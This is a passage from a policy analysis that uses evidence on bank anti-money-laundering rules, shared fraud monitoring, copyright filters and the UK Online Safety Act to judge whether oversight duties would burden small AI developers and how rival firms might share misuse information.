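Ağca and colleagues used the inverse hyperbolic sine, a transformation that works much like a logarithm but can handle zeros, so these numbers are not quite percentages. For banks with one branch in a county, which is the usual case, −0.028 means a loss of about four branches per hundred banks.

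The deposit figure of −0.392 could reflect a few small banks leaving counties altogether, rather than small banks losing 39 per cent of their deposits. On this scale, a bank with typical deposits in a county scores about 11, and a bank that leaves scores zero. If three or four in every hundred small banks left, that alone would lower the average by about 0.39. On a measure designed to handle banks that enter or leave, the figure for small banks shrank to about −0.05.

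Small banks therefore retreated from exposed counties, but only modestly. The evidence that large banks gained relative to small ones is stronger than the evidence that they opened many more branches. Large banks' net gain in branches was 0.007 in the version shown in the table and 0.032 in another. Exposed counties did not lose branches overall relative to other counties, and total deposits rose by 2 to 3 per cent. The gap between large and small banks appeared immediately and reached its full size in about two years.

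### How firm is the result?

Exposed counties have much larger populations and higher incomes than the rest, so large banks may have been moving towards them anyway. The last row of the table shows the most demanding check, in which Ağca and colleagues matched each exposed county with three others in the same state that had similar income, population and education. The deposit gap shrank but remained statistically significant, while the branch gap was no longer significant. In the matched counties, the retreat of small banks was not statistically significant on either measure.

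Other checks support the main result. The gap persisted when exposed counties were compared only with their neighbours, and when places with booming house prices were left out. It vanished when counties were labelled as exposed at random, as it should. Bank failures and takeovers followed similar patterns in both kinds of county, so a wave of mergers in exposed counties can't explain the shift.

It is less certain that compliance costs caused the shift to large banks. The paper uses the state supervisors' survey to show that compliance cost more, relative to assets, at small banks and at banks with more of their deposits in exposed counties. But the data begin in 2015, so they can't show that costs rose after 2012, and they cover staff costs for all kinds of regulation. For AML alone, the paper cites average costs of 0.83 per cent of assets at small banks and 0.08 per cent at large ones,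 from a survey by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services.

Another possible explanation is that large banks gained because the authorities treated them more leniently, which critics call "too big to jail". In 2013 the US attorney general told the Senate that bringing criminal charges against very large banks was difficult because it might damage the economy. If large banks had less to fear from prosecutors, they could take on customers that small banks now avoided, and they would have gained even if compliance had cost every bank the same share of revenue. Ağca and her co-authors could not test this directly. Suspicious activity reports rose disproportionately in exposed counties, but large banks could have been catching more crime, reporting more to protect themselves, or serving more criminals.

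The study also can't show how much AML rules contributed to the long decline in the number of US banks, from 5,338 in 2015 to 3,914 in 2024 by Siems's count. It measures the difference between exposed counties and others, so it would miss any effect that was the same everywhere. Banks have also had other reasons to merge. Hughes, Jagtiani and colleagues cite the burden of technology as well as regulation in *Does scale matter in community bank performance?* Research that Siems reviews found that small banks' costs rose only modestly after the Patriot Act and much more after the Dodd–Frank Act, the broad financial reform of 2010.

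Banking Exchange reports that, in a later St. Louis Fed study, 85 per cent of bankers said regulatory costs were important when they considered offers to buy their banks. That answer again covers all regulation, not just anti-money-laundering rules, and bankers who want lighter rules have a reason to give it.

### Did customers lose out?

Ağca and colleagues found no significant fall in lending in exposed counties relative to others. Large banks made more small-business loans and mortgages there, which offset the decline at small banks. Much of the growth was in loans backed by property or supported by government programmes. A bank can approve these using standard criteria, without the knowledge of local businesses that small banks often rely on and that a large bank with distant headquarters may lack.

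The number of businesses grew by about 1 per cent relative to other counties, with all of the growth among those with fewer than 100 employees. Employment rose in shops, restaurants and hotels. The paper's abstract mentions higher wages in such local services, but that estimate falls just short of statistical significance. Total wages did not rise, and total pay at firms with 20 to 99 employees fell. House prices went up, especially in poorer areas. Ağca and her co-authors suggest that the small banks that shrank may have lent less efficiently or had weaker compliance systems than the large banks that replaced them. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove that the shift to large banks caused the growth.

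Averages can also hide harm to particular groups. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019) reports that 40 of 86 surveyed banks with money-transmitter customers had closed at least one such account between 2014 and 2016 for reasons related to money laundering. Reg Report (2018) cites GAO's estimate, from a separate survey, that 80 per cent (±11 points) of banks near the south-western border limited or refused accounts for customers at high risk of money laundering. A migrant who sends money home through a small transmitter may be worse off even if total lending in the county stays the same.

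Rules can therefore concentrate a market without reducing supply to most customers. They can also shut out some customers whether or not the market becomes more concentrated, because large banks turn away risky business too. Similarly, if oversight duties helped large AI developers, users would not necessarily be worse off.

### What carries over to AI

The comparison with AI is closest for misuse monitoring and reporting. Small banks have been able to buy software and hire auditors for decades, yet they still spend a larger share of their budgets on this work than large banks do. We should expect a similar gap for small AI developers, even if good tools are on sale. Like banks, they may also drop risky customers or products long before they go out of business. A small developer might stop serving virologists, for example, without ever being counted among the firms harmed by regulation.

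A bank's AML work shrinks with its risks, and a credit union with few customers has little laundering to find. An AI developer with few customers, however, may still have a model capable of serious harm, which it has to evaluate as thoroughly as a large developer would. Banks have no equivalent of this work, so a small developer's minimum cost could be much higher, relative to its size, than the 2 per cent that GAO found at the smallest banks.

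Unlike an AI developer, a small bank can also close its branches in an exposed county and keep operating elsewhere, and a large bank with branches nearby can take over its customers. An AI developer serves customers everywhere through the same online service. It can block a country or withdraw a product, but it can't limit its business to less exposed counties. This also makes the effect harder to measure, because researchers can't compare the same developer in exposed and unexposed places.

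The most important difference between banking and frontier AI may be the number of firms. The United States still had nearly 4,000 banks in 2024, so most borrowers could probably find another lender, and one bank's loan is a fairly good substitute for another's. Only a handful of companies train frontier models. If oversight costs drove out even one of them, the survivors could gain considerable pricing power, as they do in Hviid and Olczak's model of fixed costs. Customers might also find a specialised model harder to replace than a standard loan. The reassuring evidence on bank lending is therefore a weak guide to how AI customers would fare.

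## Can rival firms share monitoring?

A small bank can buy monitoring software, but it can't buy a record of what its customers do at other banks. Money launderers exploit this by spreading their transactions across several banks, so that each bank sees only a part that looks harmless. People who misuse AI do much the same with accounts at several developers. Competitors can supply the missing information by sharing what they know with each other.

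Small firms gain far more from pooling than large ones. In the earlier example of a danger that arises in one conversation in a million, the small service could learn from about a thousand cases a day by pooling with the large one. The large service would gain one extra case every ten days, so on volume alone, the largest firms have the least reason to let small ones in.

### Warnings between US banks

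Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets US financial institutions share information with each other about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. If a bank notices that a customer collects many small payments and sends the total to an account at another bank, it can ask that bank what happens to the money next. The answer may clear the customer or supply the missing evidence of a crime.

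Both institutions must first register with FinCEN. The law then protects them from liability for sharing the information and for not telling the customer. McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* (2026) summarises the guidance FinCEN issued in June 2026. Institutions may exchange personal details, surveillance footage and alerts from monitoring software, even while a transaction is under way. They may not reveal that one of them has filed a suspicious activity report, unless they are preparing a joint one.

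According to FinCEN's *Information Sharing Insights*, banks, casinos, insurers and money services businesses all take part in section 314(b) information sharing, and participants numbered over 7,000 at the end of 2019. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts only slightly more, at just over 7,200. About 1,690 of them mentioned section 314(b) in a suspicious activity report that fiscal year. About 65,000 of the 4.8 million reports, or 1.4 per cent, included such a mention.

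That is still more than double the 0.61 per cent that the accounting firm Wipfli gives for 2022 in *Data shows that your FinCEN filing is paying off*. Wipfli adds that its auditors commonly find banks that registered but have never sent or received a request. The figures understate how much banks use the system, because exchanges that clear a customer produce no report. Even so, permission to share seems to do little for a bank unless it has staff with time to send and answer requests.

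The legal protection may also be weaker than it looks. Daniel Stipano, a former federal bank regulator, told American Banker that no court has tested it. He also pointed out that the statute covers money laundering, not fraud, though FinCEN now encourages banks to share information about fraud. FinCEN says fraud counts because criminals launder the proceeds.

### Sharing staff

In October 2018 FinCEN and four federal banking regulators issued a joint statement on a different form of cooperation, in which banks share compliance staff. It was meant for community banks with simple operations and a low risk of money laundering. These banks could write procedures or train employees together, or test each other's programmes, as long as nobody tested their own work. A bank that pays an outside auditor about $14,000, the average in the GAO's sample, could save much of that by exchanging testers with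 a nearby bank.

The regulators were more cautious about sharing the officer who runs a bank's anti-money-laundering programme, because that person handles confidential reports and has to follow each bank's daily business. Each bank remained responsible for its own compliance. The statement did not create a scheme for banks to join or require reports on results, so it is hard to tell how much it helped.

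Small AI developers could cut their fixed costs by sharing safety staff. If three companies shared one safety tester, each would pay a third of the salary. An investigator would be harder to share, because the job involves reading customers' conversations, and few developers would let someone who also works for a rival read them.

### Pooled monitoring in the Netherlands and Singapore

In July 2020, ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank tried something more ambitious than occasional warnings. They founded Transactie Monitoring Nederland (TMNL) to search their combined payments for signs of money laundering. Siegers, who was TMNL's chief executive, describes its purpose in *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* as finding patterns that no single bank can see. According to ACAMS's *Dutch Banks Forge Ahead With Joint Transaction Monitoring*, the designers started with business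 accounts and planned a system for raising alerts that span several banks. TMNL opened membership to other banks in November 2023 (AML Intelligence, 2023).

Some evidence suggests that pooling worked. *Information Technology Sharing Tools for Bank Institutions to Detect Financial Crimes* reports that in an early pilot, TMNL and the Dutch authorities mapped a complex laundering network in two days instead of three weeks. The head of the Dutch financial intelligence unit, which receives banks' reports, praised the quality of those reports but said it had taken a lot of trial and error to achieve. A single pilot can't show how much more crime the system would have caught in routine use.

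The project ended because of privacy law. In 2022 the Dutch government proposed a firmer legal basis for joint monitoring. The national data protection authority called the plan a "banking dragnet", according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA says money laundering bill would cause 'unprecedented mass surveillance'* (2022). The Council of State, which advises on Dutch legislation, found no proof that joint monitoring was necessary and proportionate. The campaign group Privacy First quotes the Council's warning that monitoring on this scale could lead to exclusion and discrimination.

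The European Union then agreed a new anti-money-laundering regulation that restricts this kind of sharing to high-risk customers. TMNL collected transactions above €100 regardless of the customer's risk, according to Mondaq's *Joint Approach To Money Laundering By Dutch Banks Under Fire!* (2024), a critical article by a firm that advises bank customers. In July 2024 the banks concluded that their model was incompatible with the regulation and decided to wind TMNL down, according to O'Donoghue's *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* (2024).

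The costs that had motivated the project remained. In January 2025 the finance minister, Eelco Heinen, argued that banks should be able to share customer information. DutchNews (2025) reported that about 13,000 bank employees were looking for unusual patterns, at a cost of €1.4 billion a year. Heinen also said that year that the government wanted to reconsider shared monitoring. But *Banks urged to focus money laundering checks on high risk cases* (DutchNews, 2026) reports that the large banks expect to cut about 2,600 anti-money-laundering jobs within two years as AI takes over routine work. If each large bank can automate its own monitoring cheaply, it has less reason to build a joint system that smaller banks could use.

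In April 2024 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, launched COSMIC, a platform that lets banks exchange information on suspicious customers, with six large banks. Singapore Law Watch's *New digital platform allowing banks to exchange information on suspicious customers launched* names them as DBS, OCBC, UOB, Citibank, HSBC and Standard Chartered. Legislation setting out the legal basis and safeguards for the sharing took effect on the same day.

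COSMIC also collects much less than TMNL did. A bank shares a customer's information only if the customer's profile or behaviour shows "objectively-defined indicators of suspicion", according to ZDNET's *Banks in Singapore begin sharing data to combat financial crime*. The platform initially covered the misuse of companies, the misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. With these limits, COSMIC may miss schemes in which the customer looks innocent at every bank, which TMNL was designed to find.

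Fintech News Singapore reported that by August 2026 COSMIC had led banks to file additional reports and close a significant number of suspicious accounts. MAS plans to add more banks and cover more types of crime within two years, while trying to prevent banks from dropping customers without good reason. These results come from MAS, which runs the platform, and include no figures. A closed account also doesn't prove that its owner did anything wrong.

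Singapore's smaller banks have been outside the platform since it opened, and it is expanding to "additional major banks", according to Singapore Polytechnic's *Singapore Expands Financial Crime Information-Sharing Network* (2026). If the six members turn a launderer away, the launderer can try a bank that never received the warning. Other countries have less experience. FATF's *Information Sharing to Combat Illicit Finance* (2026), by the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, describes sharing between private firms as still developing in most jurisdictions.

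### Fingerprints of known files

Online platforms have had more success with a narrower task, recognising illegal images that someone has already identified. An analyst confirms that an image shows child sexual abuse. Software then calculates a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the image, and the analyst's organisation adds it to a shared list. Platforms compare the hash of each new upload with the list, so they can recognise the image without holding a copy of the original.

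An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so platforms also use perceptual hashes, which change only slightly when someone resizes or compresses an image. PDQ, which Facebook released free in 2019, shrinks an image, measures its broad patterns of light and dark, and turns them into 256 ones and zeros. Two unrelated images typically differ in about half of these digits. Under the usual settings, two images count as a match if they differ in 31 or fewer.

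The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which is the US clearing house for child abuse reports, and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain both supply hash lists to companies. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a similar database for terrorist content in December 2016. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which those four companies founded, now runs it. The forum's members must meet conditions such as publishing regular transparency reports, and each decides under its own rules what to do about a match.

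Hashes are suited to sharing because other companies can reuse one analyst's work. An image of child abuse is illegal whatever the size of the platform, and its hash contains no information about the person who uploaded it. Terrorist content is less clear-cut, since a news report and a piece of propaganda may include the same video. That is a good reason for each company to make its own decision about a match.

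A judgement about a customer's intent is much harder to share. In the chikungunya case, even Anthropic's investigators couldn't establish what the scientists intended. Another developer that received only the label "suspicious" couldn't check it. Sharing the text of the request would also be of limited use, because the user could reword it.

Sharing judgements also multiplies mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people all use six developers' services, and each developer wrongly bans a different person. If the developers act separately, each banned person can still use the other five services. If every developer copies the others' bans, all six people lose access to all six services.

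Companies can share information about suspicious accounts and still decide for themselves how to act on it. In November 2023, the Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched Lantern, a programme that lets companies exchange details such as usernames and email addresses linked to child exploitation. A company that receives these details has to investigate them under its own policies. During the pilot, the file-storage company MEGA shared web links that helped Meta find and remove more than 10,000 Facebook and Instagram profiles, pages and accounts.

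### What AI developers exchange

Frontier developers exchange information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The founders opened membership to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and are willing to contribute to joint work. The requirement to develop and deploy frontier models excludes most small developers.

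In March 2025 the Forum announced that its member firms had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Examples might be a new way to get round a model's safeguards, an attempt to break into a developer's systems, or a test result showing that a model can help to make a weapon. The agreement focused on risks to public safety and national security, such as biological weapons and advanced cyber attacks. The members keep what they exchange confidential, so outsiders can't judge how often they use the agreement or what it has prevented.

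Developers also contact each other directly. OpenAI's tip about the political posts from Kenya led Anthropic to an account it might otherwise have missed. Such tips can reach a company outside the Forum, but only if the sender notices that the company is affected and knows whom to contact there.

More recently, members have begun to share evidence of models being copied through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. This can be far cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with it. In April Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts.

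This exchange protects the members' commercial position as well as the public. A copied model may lack the original's safeguards. It may also be a cheaper competitor, and all three accused companies publish open-weight models.

Size appears to matter more than openness for joining the Forum. Meta had published the weights of its Llama models before it joined, and OpenAI has published some too. Smaller developers, open-weight or not, mostly have to rely on what the members make public. The Forum publishes technical reports on safety practices, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish accounts of operations they have disrupted. These accounts can help a small company design its own checks, but they come out late. Anthropic published its findings about the chikungunya request about four months after its classifier blocked the request.

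A government-backed exchange could reach more firms. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a centre for sharing information on AI security threats, under the Department of Homeland Security. However, the centre was meant for critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, rather than small AI developers.

### Privacy, competition law and free riding

Conversations with an AI model can reveal even more than bank payments, so the objections to TMNL would apply more strongly to a pool of chat logs. Business customers who disliked a single developer keeping their conversations for 30 days would be unlikely to accept several rivals searching them. AI developers also lack an equivalent of section 314(b) that covers misuse in general. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share technical signs of a cyber attack, but it usually wouldn't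 cover a suspicion about someone's biology research.

COSMIC and Lantern suggest that developers can respond by sharing only limited details about accounts that have already given cause for concern. Developers can also compare lists without revealing them. If two companies hash their banned users' email addresses in the same way, identical addresses produce identical codes. A simple hash gives weak protection, because anyone can hash a list of likely addresses and look for matches. Private set intersection avoids this by letting two companies learn only which entries appear on both lists. It can link accounts that share an address or payment card, but not those of a careful operator who uses new details each time.

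Sharing also carries legal risk because US competition law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Developers that discuss prices or launch dates while exchanging threat information could be colluding, and a joint decision to refuse a customer could be an illegal boycott. Bloomberg reported that uncertainty about these rules was limiting what developers shared about distillation.

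Rival firms can probably share ordinary threat information without breaking competition law. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break that law, because technical details of an attack are very different from prices or business plans. The 2015 act added an explicit exemption for cyber threats, although Congress let it lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025 before renewing it temporarily. Developers can reduce the remaining risk by exchanging evidence and deciding separately whom to ban. This approach is harder to apply to distillation, because the suspected abuser may also be a competitor.

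Free riding would be a problem even if the law placed no limits on sharing. Suppose an investigation costs $50,000 and saves each of five developers $20,000. Together they would gain $50,000 after paying for it, but no developer would pay for it alone, because it would lose $30,000 while the other four benefited for free. Free riding may partly explain why many banks register under section 314(b) and then never use it, though a small bank may have few cases that involve other banks.

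A pool can charge fees or require contributions in return for access, but a small developer may have little money and few findings to offer. Fees that rise with revenue would solve the money problem. A large developer has some reason to share its findings without getting any in return, because an operation that misuses several companies' models is harder to run if the smaller companies can detect it too. Governments can also require companies to report serious incidents.

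### When a pool keeps others out

Newspapers provide an old example of sharing that protected its members from competition. The Associated Press (AP), an American cooperative, collected news from its member papers and supplied it to all of them. Its rules stopped members from selling news to outsiders and made it much harder for competitors of existing members to join. In 1945 the US Supreme Court upheld a ruling that these rules violated competition law. AP could still share news among its members, but it could no longer let them use its admission rules to hold back their competitors.

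In a 1985 case about a purchasing cooperative for office-supply shops, the court said that excluding a competitor isn't automatically illegal. Exclusion is more suspect when the group has market power or controls something that firms need to compete. A small AI developer can operate today without the Forum's threat information, so it would probably struggle to meet that test. Its position would change if large customers or regulators began to treat membership as proof of adequate monitoring. The developer would then lose business because it could not join, however good its own monitoring was.

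Each additional member makes it more likely that details of an unfixed vulnerability will reach an attacker. Different levels of access could limit that risk. Small developers could receive hashes, signs of malicious accounts and descriptions of fixed vulnerabilities, while a more limited group handled the most dangerous findings.

Open-weight developers need a different arrangement. Before release, they can use warnings about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities to decide what to test. After release, only the model's host can act on a warning about a malicious account, so a pool that admitted only model developers would not cover much of the use of open-weight models.

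## Did content moderation duties shut out small platforms?

A small online platform can license many moderation tools from vendors and, since 2025, download some for free, without its larger rivals' permission. Platforms have had legal duties over their users' content for much longer than AI developers have, so their experience gives some idea of whether buying or downloading tools is enough.

### Building or buying a copyright filter

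In the United States, a platform is generally not liable when its users upload pirated music or films, as long as it removes them once the copyright owner complains. The law doesn't make platforms search for pirated material, but YouTube has searched for it since 2007 with a system called Content ID. Copyright owners supply copies of their works, and the software compares every new upload with them using fingerprints, which resemble perceptual hashes of images but record how a sound or picture changes over time. When it finds a match, it blocks the video, tracks its audience or collects advertising revenue from it, depending on what the owner chose in advance.

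Google, which owns YouTube, reported in *How Google Fights Piracy* (2018) that it had invested more than $100 million in Content ID, including staff and computing power. That sum covers both the original system and improvements to it. In 2014, a Google lawyer had told Congress the figure was $60 million. Both figures come from the company, which had an interest in showing lawmakers how much it was doing about piracy.

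Most platforms couldn't spend that much, but they could license similar technology from Audible Magic, a company that didn't publish its full prices. Techdirt's *There Was Heavy Tech Lobbying On Article 13* reports that Audible Magic quoted one mid-sized company $30,000 to $60,000 a month. The article also cites academic research in which one file-hosting service paid $10,000 to $12,000 a month in 2011 and another platform paid about $25,000.

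| Choice | Reported cost | What the filter covers |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube builds Content ID | More than $100 million by 2018 | Sound, video, melodies and live streams |
| SoundCloud builds its own filter | More than €5 million, plus seven full-time staff | Sound |
| Mid-sized platform licenses Audible Magic | $10,000 to $60,000 a month | Sound and video |
| Small platform licenses Audible Magic | Under €900 a month in 2017 | Sound only, for fewer than 5,000 songs a month |

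The most expensive licence in the table costs $720,000 a year, while Google spent an average of about $9 million a year on Content ID. This comparison exaggerates the savings from licensing, because Content ID had to handle YouTube's much larger volume of video, which had reached 400 hours uploaded every minute by 2018. Still, a mid-sized platform could buy a working filter for a small fraction of what it would cost to build one.

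The licence also gave platforms access to data they could not easily have collected. According to Audible Magic's *Copyright Compliance for UGC Platforms*, more than 140,000 record labels and 1,000 film and television studios send the company their works. Its customers have included Facebook, Instagram and Twitch, which suggests that even companies able to build a filter may prefer to buy one. The file-hosting site 4shared tried a free alternative, a fingerprinting program called Echoprint. But several large industry groups refused to supply fingerprints of their recordings, so the program could not recognise those recordings.

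YouTube lets copyright owners make money from the videos its filter matches, which a smaller platform can't offer just by buying a filter. Owners chose this option for 90 per cent of Content ID's matches in 2017, so most of those videos could stay online. By the end of 2024 they had earned more than $12 billion through the system, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. A platform that can only block matches has to take down a wedding video with a famous song in it, and the couple may then upload it to YouTube. To offer the same option, a smaller platform would also need an advertising business and agreements with the copyright owners.

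Licence fees could also be a heavy burden. One music service, known publicly only by the pseudonym SoundLocker, let artists distribute their own work and was funded by advertising. Some users uploaded other people's music. Its chief executive said the service removed whatever the American record industry's trade association complained about, but Google suspended its advertising account in 2011 after it also received complaints. The association then gave SoundLocker a list of measures that would restore its good standing. One was an Audible Magic licence, which cost a third of the service's advertising revenue.

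In 2013 SoundLocker asked Audible Magic for a lower price, was refused, and dropped the filter. Within about two months the association was sending Google tens of thousands of complaints about the site, and Google closed the advertising account again, with $400,000 still in it. Audible Magic agreed to a steep discount only when SoundLocker was threatening to shut down, and the service survived at a fraction of its former size.

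This is one side of a dispute, but it shows how a vendor can fail to protect a small firm. SoundLocker paid about 33 per cent of its revenue for a filter, whereas the vendor in the invented example of AI oversight costs charged 5 per cent. SoundLocker's vendor had few competitors. No law required the filter, but SoundLocker's business partners had made it a condition of trading.

A vendor can also gain from stricter rules. Techdirt reports that the filter vendor Audible Magic lobbied for the European Union's 2019 copyright directive, which pushes platforms towards filters. Platforms now have more suppliers to choose from, such as Pex, which offers to check uploads against a registry of more than 120 million recordings.

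The AI music companies Suno and Udio have also bought filters, so neither had to assemble a library of the world's recorded music. Suno licensed Audible Magic's technology to stop users uploading copyrighted recordings, as Creative Industries News' *Suno partners with Audible Magic to prevent unauthorised user uploads* (2024) reported. Udio arranged for Audible Magic to fingerprint each song as Udio's model generates it, which helps others recognise the song later (Audible Magic, 2025).

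For most other kinds of AI misuse, nobody has the record labels' incentive to share examples. A label profits when every platform can recognise its songs, so it supplies them to any vendor that can help. A developer that has learned to recognise disguised requests for help with a weapon has much less reason to give its examples to a vendor, and some reason to keep them secret.

### Small sites and the Online Safety Act

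Copyright filters were mostly a commercial demand, but the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 imposes legal duties. Its basic duties apply to any service where users can read each other's posts, including a forum run by one volunteer. According to *Online Safety Act (New OfCom Rules)*, a post on a forum for site administrators, a small service must start by assessing the risk of illegal content and taking proportionate measures against it. These duties took effect on 17 March 2025.

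Several forums closed the day before. The campaign list *Online Safety Act* gives 16 March as the closing date of Red Passion, a site from the 1990s for fans of Wrexham's football club, and of Dads with Kids, a forum for single and divorcing fathers. The Hamster Forum also closed but kept its care guides online. The Telegraph's *Dozens of small internet forums have blocked British users or shut down* describes more such cases. Some of the sites were based abroad. Archive Team's *UK Online Safety Act 2023* lists announcements by Lobsters, Haiku and lemmy.zip of plans to block UK visitors.

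The owners gave different reasons. According to the Free Speech Union, which campaigns against restrictions on speech, the operators of the Hamster Forum wrote that the site had always been safe but that they could not meet the Act's requirements. That is a problem of resources, even if the resource was mainly a volunteer's time. Richard Fairhurst, who ran a forum for the Cotswold town of Charlbury, also complained about how much administrators of small sites have to do to comply. He closed the forum but kept the rest of the site.

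Other owners were more worried about liability. In *Lfgss shutting down 16th March 2025*, the owner of a London cycling forum announced the closure of more than 300 forums with 275,000 monthly users between them. The owner thought the risk looked low at first glance, but wrote that the Act "creates a massive liability". Over 28 years, people angry about moderation had filed false copyright notices and tried to take away the site's domain name, and the Act could give such people another way to retaliate. Melon Farmers, a website that opposes censorship, quotes a company that left the UK because of legal risk and uncertainty about enforcement.

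The size of the possible fines helps explain these fears. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a service £18 million or 10 per cent of its turnover, whichever is greater. The maximum is therefore £18 million for any company with a turnover of £180 million or less, however small its site. If the owner of a hobby forum believed there was one chance in 100,000 of the maximum fine each year, the expected cost would be £180 a year, possibly more than the server bill. An owner who earns nothing from the forum has little reason to take even that risk.

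Ofcom replies that such owners have little to fear. Its *Helping small services navigate the Online Safety Act* says the regulator will act against small, low-risk services only where that is proportionate. In most cases it will explain its concerns and let the provider fix the problem before taking formal action. The maximum fine is therefore a poor guide to what a small hobby forum would have to pay. Ofcom also offers an online tool for checking whether the Act covers a service.

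That reply is more convincing about fines than about the work of complying. A guide or template can save an owner hours, but someone still has to read it, then write the assessment and keep it current. A promise of restraint also binds a regulator less firmly than a legal exemption would. Free software can lower the cost of compliance, but owners who fear liability need a clear statement of what counts as enough.

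Parliament did not exempt small sites because the government wanted the law to cover small forums about suicide and self-harm, according to the Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at Cambridge. Ofcom has since found that the provider of one suicide forum, mentioned in several coroners' reports, failed to take proportionate measures to protect UK users. Instructions for suicide had been on the site for years, and the provider had pinned or reposted many of them.

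The closures are good evidence that the Act drove some small sites away. The owners named it as their reason, and several closed their sites just before its first duties took effect. The closures are much weaker evidence of how many sites the Act affected. Opponents of the Act compiled most of the lists, and they had no reason to record forums that did the paperwork and stayed open. An announced closure may also never happen, because the owner can change plans or hand the forum to someone else. Some volunteers may have been close to giving up anyway.

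A better test, like the study of banks in drug-trafficking counties, would compare how often small British forums closed before and after March 2025 with how often similar forums closed in countries without such a law. Researchers would also need to know where the users went, because a large platform gained only if users moved to it, for example if Wrexham fans joined a Facebook group instead of another independent forum.

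The cycling forum's case also shows a risk of shared services. Its owner ran 300 forums together, which spread the technical work over many communities but left the owner liable for all of them. One person's decision therefore put the future of all 300 in doubt.

### Osprey and Coop

The non-profit ROOST offers help with the cost of moderation. It began work in February 2025 with $27 million from Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and others, according to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* (2025). ROOST's launch letter gives the sum as $28 million. ROOST's two main products are Osprey, which detects and investigates abuse, and Coop, which helps people review it and act on it.

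Discord bought moderation from a company called Smyte until Twitter acquired Smyte in 2018 and cut off its customers. Discord then had to build its own safety systems, including a rules engine called Osprey. In *Osprey*, a post on Discord's blog, Miller and Ayu announced that the company was releasing the engine to give other companies a head start.

A rules engine checks a stream of events against conditions that a safety team has written. Bluesky, for example, had a problem with spam accounts selling T-shirts. Its rule, which is about 20 lines long, looks for a new account, from a country on a high-risk list, that links to a known spam website. If an account meets all the conditions, the rules engine, Osprey, labels it as a spammer and notifies Bluesky's moderation system, which takes action. Analysts can also search past events, for instance to find every account that last signed in from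 a particular internet address.

ROOST (2026) published a case study of Bluesky's adoption of Osprey. Bluesky already had its own rules engine, but analysts had to ask engineers to write new rules. With Osprey, analysts write rules themselves, and the number of new rules rose from 13 to 22 a month. Osprey handles more than 100,000 enforcement actions a day. Bluesky also expects to save about $70,000 a year on data storage, a cut of roughly 70 per cent.

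ROOST's figures show that free software can work on a large and growing service, but not that Bluesky now catches a larger share of abuse. The case study doesn't estimate how much abuse remains or how many of the 100,000 daily actions are mistakes. Bluesky also wasn't a typical small platform. It had about 39 million users by September 2025, as well as a safety team and engineers. The engineers had to connect Osprey to Bluesky's stream of events, write functions for its moderation actions, package the results, and build a receiver to carry out those actions.

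Coop began as a commercial product called Cove. When software flags a post, Coop sends it to the right queue, shows a reviewer the post and the user's history, and records the decision. It also works with tools that match known images of child abuse, and can send a report directly to the US clearing house. The first full version, which ROOST released in June 2026, automatically adds the user's IP address to each report. That may reduce the number of reports too vague for the clearing house to pass to the right police force.

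Kyodo, a messaging platform with a small team, is closer to the kind of company that might otherwise go without moderation tools. In ROOST's *Coop 1.0*, Kyodo's chief executive credits Coop with catching threats, especially to children, that the company had previously missed. Kyodo's users have sent more than 150 million messages, so Coop handles a real workload. But the chief executive gives no numbers for this improvement, and a customer's praise in a product announcement is weak evidence of how well the product works in general.

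Adoption is still modest. ROOST names Bluesky, Discord and Matrix as users of Osprey, which Discord built. Its project page for Coop names Kyodo, the office software company Notion, and Musubi, which sells a hosted version of Coop to companies that don't want to run it themselves. According to Off Protocol's podcast *Episode 9*, Bluesky also uses Coop. Other organisations may be using the tools without telling anyone, since nobody needs permission to download them.

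Discord's *How ROOST is advancing online safety* counts more than 360 million users on platforms with open-source safety tools, but that figure can be misleading. Bluesky's 39 million users are only about 11 per cent of the total, and most of the rest are probably Discord's own users, whom Osprey already protected before ROOST existed.

### What free software leaves unpaid

One company that uses Coop and has tens of millions of users estimates that it has cut its yearly spending on safety tools by about 95 per cent. ROOST doesn't name the company. Even if the estimate is right, tools are only part of a company's safety budget. If they made up a fifth of that budget, a 95 per cent saving on tools would reduce the total by 19 per cent.

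Most of the remainder would pay for staff. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one reviewer on duty at all times takes more than four people working 40 hours each, and probably five to cover holidays. Five reviewers at an assumed $50,000 a year each would cost $250,000 a year, more than three times what Bluesky expects to save on storage. A small platform can manage with daytime reviewers only, but a report at night of a child in danger may then wait until morning.

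Someone must also decide what the reviewers should remove. ROOST sensibly leaves this to each platform, since a forum for cancer patients and a game for children need different rules. ROOST's *Trust & Safety Across the Fediverse*, written for communities that run their own linked social networks, presents this as an advantage because free software lets communities spend more time on their policies. But they still need the time, and someone who can write a policy that two reviewers will interpret the same way.

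Legal advice is a separate expense. Coop can fill in much of a report to the clearing house, but it can't tell a company whether a disturbing drawing is illegal in each country where it has users, or how long it may keep the evidence. According to the Tech Coalition's *How to build child safety capability without starting from scratch*, many technology companies have no child safety specialists. They may not know which questions to ask a lawyer.

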